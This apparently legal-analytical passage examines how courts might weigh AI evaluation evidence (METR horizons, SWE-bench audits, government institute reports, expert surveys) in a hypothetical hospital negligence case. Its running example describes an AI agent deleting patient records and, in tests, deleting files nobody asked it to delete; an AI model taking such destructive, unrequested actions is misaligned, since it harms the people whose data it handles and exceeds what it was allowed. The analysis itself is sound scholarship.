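Unreviewed work can receive checks that peer review rarely provides. An author may publish her code and data so that others can repeat the analysis, and readers can point out mistakes within days. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* is a forum post by someone who had written one of METR's test tasks. The writer distrusted METR's estimates of how long people needed to complete tasks, partly because the people METR timed could give up and mostly had to stop after eight hours. The writer made substantial changes to the post after METR's researchers replied, and the exchange left a public record of what each side had conceded.

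METR's correction to its time-horizon estimates shows both the value and the limits of openness. To estimate a time horizon, METR fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, then finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Until 3 March 2026, the calculation included a penalty that made these curves too shallow. The strongest models still succeed at many of METR's longest tasks, so a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR reports that fixing the mistake cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%.

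Other people had already relied on METR's old figures. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a forum post, used the January estimates to argue that horizons were growing about tenfold a year and that this suggested a median of three years until artificial general intelligence. METR could correct its own page, but not every forecast based on it. An expert who cites such a forecast in court should check whether the numbers behind it have changed.

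At least one other source of doubt was larger than the mistake. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over seven. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) discloses that METR had measured human completion times for only five of its 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In *Time horizon limitations* (2026), published before the correction, a METR researcher warned that the tasks were tidier than real work and that different ways of timing people could change the results by more than 25%.

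A developer that relied on the January figures was not careless merely because METR later found an error. A developer that treated the figures as precise despite METR's warnings would be harder to excuse. Because the study's code and data are open, outsiders can check METR's calculations, but they can't inspect most of its tasks. METR keeps about 85% of the tasks private, for the good reason that companies could train models on public ones.

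SWE-bench Verified received more checking before people relied on it. It is a set of 500 real programming problems, with automatic tests to check whether a model has solved each one. A leading conference had accepted the paper on the original benchmark, and in 2024 OpenAI had software developers screen the 500 problems. Companies then widely used the scores to advertise and compare models.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the full benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Faulty tests lower a model's score and leaked problems raise it, so nobody can correct an old score by a fixed amount. The research organisation Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September. A developer that now quotes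 an old SWE-bench score to a jury should disclose these findings.

### Weighing D's papers and posts

D may qualify as an expert without any publications. But if D relies on earlier writing, the court should ask:

- **Did D write it before the lawsuit?** If the developer claims that D changed position for a fee, a consistent post from before anyone hired D can help to rebut that.
- **Can other people repeat the work?** They need the code, the data, the exact model version and the results of failed runs as well as successful ones.
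- **Has anyone independent repeated it?** Citations and votes are poor substitutes, because people can cite or recommend an experiment they have never checked.
- **How did D respond to criticism?** A dated correction that explains what changed is better evidence of care than an unexplained edit or a deleted post.
- **Does the conclusion survive reasonable changes to the method?** D should be able to say what happens if someone leaves out a few tasks or uses a different statistical model.
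- **Did D test something similar?** A careful paper on chatbots may say little about an agent that can delete hospital records.
- **Did qualified reviewers examine it?** Acceptance by a good conference deserves some credit, but it does not answer the other questions.

By these standards, a forum post with complete test logs could be more useful than a conference paper about a secret test. If D's posts only express general distrust of AI companies, they show that D held that opinion before the lawsuit but give the court no reason to agree with it.

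D's writing could also help the developer. Suppose D argued in a 2025 post that capability tests were enough for an office agent, then told the jury the opposite. Under the current federal rule, the developer could use the post to attack D's credibility, but could not normally offer it as proof that the tests were enough, because D did not write it under oath. Chief Justice Roberts (2026) has sent Congress an amendment, due to take effect on 1 December 2026, that removes the oath requirement for inconsistent statements by witnesses who testify and face cross-examination. The jury could then treat the post as evidence that the tests were enough, and D would need to explain what had happened since 2025 to justify the change of mind.

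## Government institutes and international scientific reports as neutral authority

A judge who is unsure how much to trust A's employer, B's funder or D's forum posts may prefer to rely on a public body. Several now assess AI. Government institutes in Britain and the United States test models themselves, while three international groups of scientists mainly review other people's research.

### The bodies and their terms

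The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's science and technology department. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. Both were called "AI safety institutes" until 2025.

The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit of governments at Bletchley Park in 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about a hundred experts contribute. The second full edition appeared in February 2026.

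The United Nations panel is newer. Minkara dates its founding to August 2025 and says that its 40 members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. They serve for three years and must report annually. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026) reports that three international bodies, including UNESCO, reviewed more than 2,600 candidates.

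The European Union's AI Act provides for a scientific panel to advise the European Commission on general-purpose models.

| Body | Who chooses its people | Who pays | Access to models | Treatment of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | British taxpayers | Voluntary agreements with companies, mostly on unpublished terms | Gives the institute's findings and their limits, not individual dissents |
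| CAISI | The US Commerce Department | American taxpayers | Voluntary agreements, beginning with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 | The same |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair and organisers choose the writers; governments nominate advisers | Mainly the British government, which supplies the secretariat | None of its own | Notes where experts disagree, but the writers control the text |
| UN panel | The General Assembly, on the Secretary-General's recommendation | The UN supports its work | None of its own | Members try to reach consensus |
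| EU panel | The European Commission | Mainly the EU | The Commission can demand access and appoint panel members to evaluate a model | Warnings to the Commission must include reasons |

Only the EU panel can benefit from compulsory access. If its members warn of a risk across the EU, the Commission may examine the model, including its source code, and fine a company that refuses. But these powers concern compliance with the Act and very large risks, so the Commission probably wouldn't use them on an office agent.

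UN News' *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* (2026) reports that the UN panel's first report was due by July and that its members might struggle to agree, because attitudes to regulation differ so much. If they do agree, a court should check whether they settled the disputed point or chose wording vague enough for everyone to accept.

### Ways for a finding to reach a court

An institute's test report is hearsay in an American court if a party offers it to prove what the testers found. It may still be admissible under the public-records exception in Rule 803(8). In civil cases, the exception covers a public office's factual findings from a legally authorised investigation, unless the opposing party shows that the source or the circumstances make them untrustworthy.

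The Supreme Court read the exception broadly in *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988). A Navy instructor and her student had died on a training flight, and their spouses sued the companies that made and serviced the plane. A Navy investigator thought pilot error was the most probable cause. The court held that the jury could see this opinion, because "factual findings" can include conclusions drawn from an investigation. It did not decide whether a report's legal conclusions were admissible.

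A CAISI finding that an agent deleted files because of a fault in its training might therefore qualify, but a statement that the agent's developer was negligent might not. The developer could argue that a voluntary test is not a legally authorised investigation and that the report is untrustworthy. In their notes, the rule-makers tell judges to consider how promptly the officials investigated, how skilled they were, whether they held a hearing and whether they had a motive to favour one result.

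The rule's wording doesn't limit it to American offices, so a party could try to invoke it for a British report. Bengio's group of experts would be harder to describe as a public office.

Congress has barred the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports and NIST's reports on collapsed buildings as evidence in lawsuits for damages. CAISI is part of NIST, but the ban on building reports does not cover its AI tests. AI companies may ask for a similar ban, since they could stop offering models for testing if the results kept appearing in lawsuits against them.

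Judicial notice is quicker but much narrower. Under Rule 201, a judge may accept a fact without evidence if nobody could reasonably dispute it, and a civil jury must then treat it as proven. A judge could notice the International AI Safety Report's publication date and contents, but should not notice the truth of a disputed statement in it.

A federal judge may also appoint an expert, whom both sides can question. In 1996, Judge Sam Pointer appointed four scientists to examine claims that silicone breast implants caused disease, and two years later they reported that the evidence did not support a link. A judge in an AI case could appoint a member of one of the international panels, though few hospital groups could wait two years for an answer.

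The easiest course is usually for a party's own expert to rely on the public report under Rule 703, provided she analyses it herself.

English courts admit official reports more readily. In *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014), the family of a passenger killed in a plane crash sued the pilot. The Court of Appeal allowed them to use the official accident report, including its expert opinions, and left the trial judge to decide how much weight to give it. An English judge could treat an AI Security Institute report in the same way.

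### Documents without an official to question

OpenAI tried to use official documents in *Musk v. Altman*. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had investigated its plan to become a for-profit public benefit corporation, and neither had objected. Musk argued that evidence of their decisions was hearsay, that they had applied different legal standards, and that the jury should make up its own mind.

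The US District Court for the Northern District of California let OpenAI's witnesses say that they had negotiated with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, but not what the attorneys general had decided. The judge excluded two press releases, Delaware's letter of non-objection, and a memorandum of understanding with California, which stated that it had "no impact on any other case". She thought that the documents would give the jury a one-sided account of the negotiation, and that Musk could not test that account by cross-examination because nobody from either office was due to testify.

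The ruling should not keep out every government report. Press releases and a letter of non-objection are poor evidence of facts, but a test report may describe the method and results in detail. The ruling would, however, seriously hinder a developer that wanted to tell the jury, "The government tested our agent and raised no objection." Officials may have had no power to object, or may have been looking for something else.

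A party may not be able to call the official as a witness. In *Touhy v. Ragen* (1951), the Supreme Court held that a court could not punish an FBI agent for obeying the Attorney General's order not to produce records a prisoner had demanded. Many federal departments, including Commerce, have since made rules requiring staff to get permission before they testify about official work. A party can challenge a refusal, but that takes time. Even with permission, the official may be allowed only to describe a test, not to give an opinion on it.

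An American litigant would probably need help from the British courts to compel a British official to testify. Members of the UN panel may be immune from having to testify about their work unless the UN waives that immunity.

### Climate reports in court

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the most encouraging precedent for the AI panels. Its scientists review published research, and governments approve the summaries line by line. Jessica Wentz and Radley Horton count at least 48 American judicial opinions that cite the IPCC, and say none casts doubt on its credibility on climate science (*Authors' Defense of the "Reference Guide on Climate Science"*, 2026). They were defending their own work and did not publish the full list, but their examples include the Supreme Court's decision in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007).

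In another of their examples, *Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. EPA* (2012), opponents of climate rules complained that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had relied on the judgment of the IPCC and other bodies instead of its own. The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed, saying that the agency did not have to "re-prove the existence of the atom" whenever it faced a scientific question.

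Decisions like that help a litigant in an AI case only a little. The judges were reviewing whether a government agency could reasonably rely on the IPCC, while a jury in a negligence case has to decide what a company should have done.

AI panels could make their reports easier to use in court by grading their confidence in each finding, as the IPCC does. Wentz and Horton point out that IPCC scientists are "virtually certain" that the lower atmosphere has warmed, but have "low confidence" in estimates of how warming varies with height in one part of it. If a lawyer quotes only the first finding, others can use the same report to correct the omission.

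### The dispute over glyphosate

Litigation can follow when public bodies disagree, as it did over the weedkiller Roundup. In 2015, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classed glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, as "probably carcinogenic to humans", while the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considers it unlikely to cause cancer. Thousands of people with non-Hodgkin lymphoma sued Roundup's maker, Monsanto.

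The two bodies disagree partly because they assess different things. IARC assesses hazard, meaning whether something can cause cancer under some conditions. A regulator also assesses risk, which depends on how much of the substance people are exposed to. Judge Vince Chhabria, who oversaw the federal cases, ruled in 2018 that IARC's classification could not prove by itself that glyphosate causes lymphoma at the doses people receive, so the claimants needed experts who could show that it does.

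In the first federal trial, *Hardeman v. Monsanto*, the jury heard about IARC's classification and about three regulators that had rejected it. In 2021 the federal appeals court for the western states upheld the judge's decision to admit this evidence and leave out findings from other regulators. That seems sensible, because a long list of agencies could have tempted the jurors to decide by counting how many were on each side.

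Each side also attacked the other's claim to neutrality. Christopher Portier, a scientist who had advised IARC's glyphosate group, agreed to work for claimants' lawyers soon after the classification. The group's chairman admitted under questioning that he had known of unpublished data showing no link, which IARC's rules did not allow the group to consider. Monsanto employees had discussed ghost-writing scientific papers in internal emails.

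AI tests raise a similar problem about hazard and risk. If a government tester gives an agent unlimited permissions and coaxes it into deleting a database, the test shows that the agent can do this. The hospital group would still need evidence that such a deletion was likely enough in ordinary office work that a careful developer would have guarded against it.

### The chapter removed from the judges' manual

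Federal judges have had their own guide to science, the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), since 1994. The National Academies produce it with the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education body of the federal courts. The fourth edition came out on 31 December 2025 with new chapters on AI and climate science, the latter by Wentz and Horton.

On 29 January 2026, West Virginia's attorney general, John McCuskey (2026), and 26 colleagues asked the center to withdraw it. They complained that both authors had supported climate lawsuits, apparently not consulted scientists who disagreed with them, and suggested that judges consider whether an expert's evidence was consistent with the IPCC's findings. The attorneys general thought this put the courts on one side of cases that judges had yet to decide. ProPublica quotes West Virginia's solicitor general objecting to the assumption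 that some evidence is "automatically more credible".

The center's director, Judge Robin Rosenberg (2026), replied in one sentence on 6 February that the center had omitted the chapter, but gave no reason. Two weeks later the Montana Department of Justice (2026) sent the Academies a letter from 21 attorneys general saying the center had removed the chapter "because it is not appropriate for use by federal judges".

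In a second letter, on 24 February, Rosenberg (2026) wrote that a committee of judges and scientists had chosen the manual's topics after hearing from more than 1,000 federal judges. The committee had then reviewed each chapter for accuracy and objectivity, with comments from outside reviewers. So the center dropped the chapter without saying that it was wrong, and its director later defended the process that produced it.

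The Academies kept the chapter on their website for another six months. Clark's *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered officials in July to look into the Academies' federal funding. The Academies took the chapter down on 7 August for a review of how they had produced it. Eos' *Climate science has no place in scientific reference manual for judges* (2026) quotes their statement that the review was "not about the validity of climate science".

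Some complaints about process now look stronger than they did in January. *"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies* (Pielke, 2026) describes emails that Republican congressional investigators have since published. In 2023 the center told Michael Burger, a lawyer for local governments suing oil companies, that he should not be an author because of that work. Burger told Wentz and Horton the next day that he would contribute "behind the scenes", and he later edited a draft. Pielke is a long-standing critic of the chapter, and Wentz has said Burger wrote none of its text. But edits from a lawyer whom the center had asked to step aside are a real conflict of interest, even if every scientific statement in the chapter is correct.

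There was also political pressure. *Attorney General Bonta Sends Letter to Federal Judicial Center* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, announced that 23 attorneys general opposed the chapter's removal and called it a response to partisan pressure. A judge can't tell from the removal whether the chapter's science was bad, or from its earlier inclusion whether its authors were disinterested. The manual's new AI chapter could be removed under similar pressure if AI companies or their critics come to think it helps the other side.

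### How neutral the AI bodies are

An institute that depends on voluntary access has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. A company can choose which version to submit and how long the testers have it. When the British and American institutes reported on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, they called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. Dependence on the company does not mean that they softened anything, but a judge should ask whether the company could see the report before publication, demand changes or end the arrangement.

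Governments also change what their institutes look for. When British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. If its report on a model doesn't mention discrimination, that is therefore no evidence that the model treats people fairly, and C, the AI ethics scholar, could properly explain this to a jury. In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary renamed the American institute CAISI and criticised the use of national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. That autumn CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones, and the Secretary cited the results as a warning against foreign AI. The tests may have been sound, but a court hearing a claim against DeepSeek would want to see the data.

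International panels are also subject to national politics. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the United States requested a recorded vote on the appointments and voted against them.

Many of the people involved belong to the camps whose dispute the court hopes to avoid. Bengio researches catastrophic risk, and Stuart Russell was a senior adviser on the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Paul Christiano, who also fears a catastrophe, became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024.

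Arvind Narayanan, who thinks of AI as normal technology, was also a senior adviser in 2025. Agreement among Bengio, Russell and Narayanan on a point about testing is stronger evidence than agreement within one camp. But a court should not assume that every adviser endorses every sentence, since the writers had the final say.

These bodies are also less separate than their names suggest. The UK AI Security Institute houses the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, and the report cites the institute's research. If the defendant quotes a finding from the report and then quotes the institute's paper that the finding comes from, the defendant has presented the same evidence to the jury twice.

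### A finding about tests and a duty to take care

Everyone in the hospital case could accept the International AI Safety Report's finding of an "evaluation gap" between tests and real use and still disagree about what follows from it. B could argue that nobody should release an agent based on such tests. A safety engineer might say that a company can release it if a person has to approve every deletion. A, the developer's researcher, could reply that imperfect tests were the best available and that the developer used them competently.

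To choose between them, a court needs facts that are not in the finding. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Learned Hand suggested a way to set out those facts, by comparing the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the size of the loss.

If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of destroying a hospital's records, at a cost of $20 million, the expected loss is $20,000 a year. Requiring a person's approval would save $18,000 a year on average if it prevented nine in ten of these accidents. If money were the only consideration, the approval requirement would look like an obvious precaution at $5,000 a year and a poor bargain at $100,000, even though the evaluation gap is the same in both cases.

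The International AI Safety Report is intended to summarise evidence for policymakers without recommending particular policies. The UN's scientific panel on AI is similarly instructed to inform governments without telling them what to do. Britain's AI Safety Institute said when it started that its tests would not designate any system as "safe" and that it would not be responsible for a company's decision to release one.

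### An institute's report in the running case

Suppose the UK AI Security Institute tested the hospital's agent for two weeks before its release, at the developer's invitation. The testers reported that it was bad at breaking into computer networks, and that in 3 of 150 ordinary office tasks it deleted files nobody had asked it to delete.

The developer would emphasise the first result, and perhaps that the institute did not advise against release, but neither helps it much. The hospital's records were lost without any break-in, and an institute that declines to call systems safe can't be counted among the experts who accept the developer's tests as adequate. For the same reason, the report would do little to establish a responsible body under *Bolam*.

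The three deletions are much more damaging. If the developer received the report before the release, the hospital group can use it to show that the developer had been warned. To prove in an American court that the agent deleted the files, the hospital group would need Rule 803(8), a witness from the institute or other admissible evidence.

The developer might answer that it retrained the agent after the test, or that three deletions are too few to mean much. Three in 150 is 2%, but with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 6%. Even the lower figure would mean around four unrequested deletions in every 1,000 tasks, which is a lot for a program with access to patient records. D could repeat the test on the version the hospital used and be cross-examined on the results, which would address both the retraining argument and the absence of an official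 witness.

Suppose B helped write the chapter on testing in the International AI Safety Report. B may still cite the chapter, and it carries more weight than B's opinion alone because the other contributors accepted it. But the hospital group should not present it to the jury as a neutral body's independent confirmation of what B said.

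## Expert surveys as evidence of accepted practice

A government test can show how an agent behaves, but not how many competent people would have released it. On that question, A (the developer's researcher) and D (the independent evaluator) may each be describing a few colleagues' opinions. A survey could replace their impressions with a count. Researchers have run several surveys on AI safety since 2023, and lawyers for both sides will want to quote the percentages.

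### What experts recommend and what developers do

An expert can believe that every developer should hire outside auditors and also know that few do. The customary care standard depends on custom, which her recommendation does not prove. Her recommendation also does not defeat a *Bolam* defence by itself, because an expert can accept a practice as proper and still prefer a better one. Under the ordinary reasonable care standard, a jury can consider both what experts recommend and what developers do.

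*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges a gap between "the state of the art and the state of practice" in AI safety and says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. If so, a survey of what experts recommend will make industry practice look more careful than it is.

American medical law may be moving away from custom. In May 2024, the American Law Institute approved its first restatement of medical malpractice law, which commentators cited by Healthcare Perspectives Blog see as a shift away from the traditional approach. Custom still carries great weight in most states, however, and doctors seem to prefer it. *Determining the standard of care in medical malpractice* (2002) describes a focus group of 13 physicians and 7 attorneys in which the physicians preferred a customary standard to a "reasonable" one.

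### The 2023 survey of recommended practices

In April and May 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked experts about 50 measures that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence might take to reduce risk. They invited 92 people and received 51 replies. There were 25 respondents from AI companies, 13 from academia and 13 from civil society (think tanks and nonprofits), though some may be counted twice because respondents could name more than one sector.

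Respondents rated statements that companies "should" do something on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Fifty of the 51 respondents (98%) agreed that companies should assess risks before release, run dangerous-capability evaluations, commission third-party audits, restrict unsafe uses and hire external red teams. On average, 85% agreed with each statement. Even the least popular idea, telling rival companies before releasing a powerful model, had slightly more support than opposition.

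Schuett and colleagues did not sample respondents at random. They chose organisations, then people within them, judging expertise by publications and jobs. They admit that they probably favoured people they knew, and that their list leaned strongly towards specialists in the safety and governance of very advanced AI. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind. A court should hesitate to treat the views of these 11 colleagues as independent evidence of the field's opinion.

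Company respondents agreed with the statements more than academics or people in civil society did, so a developer cannot dismiss the high agreement as its critics' wishes. But the statements were easy to agree with. Schuett and colleagues suspect that people would have agreed less if the statements had set out exactly what companies should do. The statement on third-party audits, for example, does not specify how much access an auditor needs, how long an audit should last, what result should stop a release, or whether companies should start now or wait until their models are more powerful.

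In the running case, A could point out that 98% of respondents approved of dangerous-capability evaluations, which the developer ran. The hospital group could reply that just as many wanted outside auditors and external red teams, but the developer relied on its own staff. Neither figure shows that a good result on the developer's tests was enough to justify the release.

The same paper shows how far companies' conduct can differ from what experts recommend. Respondents generally thought that companies should have a chief risk officer, a board committee on risk and an internal audit team, but Schuett and colleagues found no public evidence that the leading companies had any of these. OpenAI had announced plans to commission third-party audits, but they found no similar statements from Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Almost three years later, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier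 AI Auditing*, were still working towards rigorous outside assessment of the leading companies.

### What missing replies and small samples can hide

The 98% figure covers only the people who replied, and another 41 were invited but did not answer. Support among all 92 people invited could therefore range from 54% (50 of 92), if all 41 would have rejected third-party audits, to 99% (91 of 92), if all 41 would have approved them. The true figure is probably much closer to 99%, since it is hard to see why every opponent but one would have stayed silent, but that is a guess. Even the full range leaves out experts who were not invited.

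Even a perfectly random survey with no missing replies could also miss a small minority. Suppose that 1.1% of a large field thinks third-party audits unnecessary, which is about the share that the eleven spinal surgeons in *De Freitas* would make up of a thousand surgeons. The chance that a random sample of 51 people includes no one from that minority is 0.989^51, or about 57%. A survey would need 271 respondents to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

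One dissenter in a small survey is weak evidence of how many experts in the field disagree. If one person in a random sample of 51 disagrees, the 95% confidence interval for the share of dissenters in the field runs from about 0.05% to 10%. In a field of 5,000 people, that is anywhere from three people to about 500.

A survey can therefore show that experts widely approve of a practice, but it cannot rule out a small responsible body that opposes it. If the developer skipped an outside audit, 98% approval of such audits would not defeat a *Bolam* defence in England. The developer would still need to find competent people who accept releasing such an agent without an audit, and present their reasons to the judge. In Pennsylvania, where a school of thought needs a considerable number of supporters, near-unanimous approval of audits would weaken the developer's defence more.

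### Later surveys

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts, out of 303 invited. The experts judged whether each of 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, discrimination, and threats to public safety such as chemical or biological weapons. Depending on the risk, 62% to 87% thought third-party audits before release would reduce it, and 70% to 86% thought the same of risk assessments before release.

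These respondents had more varied expertise than the 2023 group, and 18% specialised in discrimination and bias. But few people from industry took part. They made up about 17% of those invited and 8% of those who replied. Roughly 6 of the 52 people invited from industry replied, compared with more than a quarter of the invited academics.

Uuk and colleagues told participants to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well, and that a competent regulator supervised them. A respondent could think audits would work under those conditions but see little value in an audit that a company arranges for itself. A lawyer therefore cannot use her approval of audits to show that a careful developer would have commissioned one voluntarily.

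The written comments may be more useful to the hospital group than the percentages. Several experts warned that a risk assessment depends heavily on who conducts it, and some worried that a company's own staff would be biased towards release. These concerns apply directly to the developer's tests, but a judge would want to hear from someone who could defend the concerns under questioning.

For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research by how much each could reduce severe harm and how much progress $10 million could buy. Fifty-three replied, rating about five areas each on average. The top-ranked area, predicting new capabilities as models grow, received only three ratings for importance. Nine people rated the importance of monitoring AI agents, giving it an average of 4.67 out of 5.

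That high score could mislead a jury. It shows that a few specialists want more research on monitoring, perhaps because the existing tools are poor, but it isn't evidence that developers already monitor their agents well, or that a developer is careless if it doesn't use a tool that researchers are still trying to build. O'Brien and colleagues also defined severe harm as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses, far beyond the damage in the hospital case.

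For each survey, the table gives the share of invited people who would be known to agree with a statement if everyone who replied had agreed with it.

| Survey | Invited | Replied | Question | Minimum support if all who replied agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues | 92 | 51 | What should companies do? | 55% |
| Uuk and colleagues | 303 | 76 | Which measures would work if the law required them? | 25% |
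| O'Brien and colleagues | 515 | 53 | Which research is worth funding? | 10% |

The surveys are not fully independent either. Noemi Dreksler worked on both the 2023 and 2024 surveys, and Uuk and colleagues took many of their 27 measures from earlier work that included the 2023 survey. This overlap makes the results easier to compare, but if two surveys share an omission, neither can be used to correct it.

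The surveys from 2026 do not fill the gap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts about risks in general, and the experts held developers and governments most responsible for dealing with them. *Studying People to Study AI* asked 93 people who described themselves as working on AI safety or ethics about their own research methods, not about decisions to release a product.

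More specific questions might reveal much less agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes asking American and Chinese experts which methods best address each risk, and predicts "many contradictory responses and no clear majority". Although only a prediction, this fits the suspicion that the 2023 statements won support partly because they were vague.

### Comparisons of what companies do

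Comparisons of companies come closer to the conduct that a court must examine under a customary standard. Some compare the safety policies that developers publish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds many similarities between these policies. Most cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour, while a minority also cover harms such as large-scale discrimination. A policy written for disasters may not mention the loss of a hospital's records, so the omission is poor evidence that the company thinks precautions against that loss are unnecessary.

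A policy also records what a company has promised to do, and the company can change that promise. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. To prove a custom, a lawyer needs the policy versions in force when the developer released its agent and evidence that companies followed them.

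The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine companies on their conduct as well as their policies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, seven researchers and governance experts set the grades, using public information and material from the companies. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, a C+, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In risk assessment, three companies received a C+, two received some form of D, and four failed.

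These grades combine facts with the reviewers' opinions about what companies ought to do. A lawyer should look for the facts on which a grade is based, such as whether a company let outsiders test a model before release. Four companies, including Mistral, did not answer the institute's questionnaire, so the reviewers may have known less about them. Mistral says the framework does not suit its approach to developing models. eWeek cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

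Either side could use the industry's poor grades. Under a customary care standard, the developer could argue that it was no worse than its competitors, since none of them did well. The hospital group could argue under *The T.J. Hooper* that the grades show the whole industry is too slack.

### What surveys of doctors have taught

Lawyers and doctors have already debated whether surveys could replace hired experts in malpractice cases. The paediatrician William Meadow and the law professor Cass Sunstein think courts rely too heavily on experts' memories of what their colleagues do. In *Statistics, Not Experts* (2001), they tested such memories for the treatment of bacterial meningitis, a brain infection that doctors need to treat quickly with antibiotics. They used a questionnaire to ask specialists how long a child with symptoms would typically wait for antibiotics in the specialists' own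 hospitals, then compared the answers with hospital records.

| Source | Typical wait for antibiotics |
|---|---|
| 54 emergency specialists, from memory | 46 minutes |
| 23 infectious-disease specialists, from memory | 80 minutes |
| Records of 93 children at two Chicago hospitals | 120 minutes |
| Published records of 200 children in South Carolina and California | 114 to 126 minutes |

The specialists remembered treatment as faster than the records suggest, even though they had no lawsuit to win. A doctor who took 100 minutes might look careless compared with their estimates but quick compared with the records. The specialists were describing their own hospitals, which may have been faster than the ones in the records, but similar results from three states make this less likely to explain the whole difference.

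A and D could make the same mistake about AI testing. A may sincerely remember the company's most thorough tests and forget the releases it rushed. D may remember the best developers and assume others do the same. A survey about what "usually" happens will collect these errors on a larger scale, so it would be better to ask for the dates, test plans and results of each company's latest release.

Researchers at the University of Iowa tried surveying doctors about particular cases. Relias Media's *Physician surveys could be used in malpractice cases* describes their proposal to question a random group of the defendant's peers and use the combined answers to identify customary care. Cramm, Hartz and Green (2002) presented the idea to a legal audience in *Ascertaining Customary Care in Malpractice Cases: Asking Those Who Know*.

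The Iowa team wrote short descriptions of real malpractice cases and asked doctors whether they would have referred the patient to a specialist. In three closed cases, 47%, 78% and 88% of the primary care doctors who replied would have made a different decision from the defendant. In the third case, about one in eight would have made the same decision. An American court looking for the usual practice might find against that defendant, but an English court could still accept the minority as a responsible body of opinion.

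The team also changed some details to see what affected the answers. Changing the patient's outcome had little effect, but changing the symptoms had a large one. This is encouraging because it suggests that doctors judged the decision on the facts available at the time. AI experts might find that harder if they had already read about the hospital's records in the news.

*An Alternative Method of Determining Standard of Care*, a later project by Graber, Hartz and colleagues, shows how to prepare the facts for a survey. They asked doctors about a patient who had gone into hospital with abdominal pain. Each doctor received a summary of the medical record with the patient characteristics and medical decisions most likely to have affected the outcome. Whoever writes such a summary has considerable power over the result, so both sides should see it before anyone answers.

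Practice can also change between the event and the survey. *Statistics, Not Memories* (Meadow, Bell and Sunstein, 2003) reports that doctors' use of steroids for women at risk of premature labour rose from 8% in 1985 to 20% in 1990, 52% in 1995 and 75% in 2000. A survey in 2000 would have been a poor guide to what doctors did in 1990. AI testing changes faster than obstetrics, so even a year's delay could matter.

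### How courts judge a survey

Judges see surveys most often in trademark cases, where a company may ask shoppers whether they confuse two brands. American courts consider whether the survey covered the right people, the sample represented them, the questions were clear and neutral, and the researchers reported the answers accurately. Small faults usually reduce the weight a judge gives a survey, but serious ones can lead the judge to exclude it.

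The 2023 survey would face criticism for its sampling and wording. Its organisers picked the experts and worded every statement as something companies should do. People tend to agree with survey statements, especially when agreeing has no consequences for them. It would be more neutral to describe an agent, list several precautions with their costs, and ask which ones, if any, a careful company would take before release.

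The developer could also object that survey answers are hearsay. In *Zippo Manufacturing v. Rogers Imports* (1963), a federal judge in New York held that the hearsay rule should not exclude a properly conducted survey. One reason is that the rule has an exception for a person's statements about her present state of mind, including her beliefs.

The hearsay exception for statements of present state of mind may make a survey of recommendations easier to admit than a survey of conduct, although the customary care standard depends on conduct. "I think developers should hire auditors" describes what the speaker believes now, whereas "My company hired auditors last year" describes a past event, and the exception does not normally let a party use someone's memory to prove the event she remembers.

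Meadow and Sunstein argue that the hearsay rule should not be a serious obstacle to using statistics on practice. They would admit published figures under the exception for learned treatises and let experts rely on unpublished ones under Rule 703. They acknowledge that an Illinois court refused to allow references to treatises whose authors it could not question, but they call this reading of the rule anachronistic.

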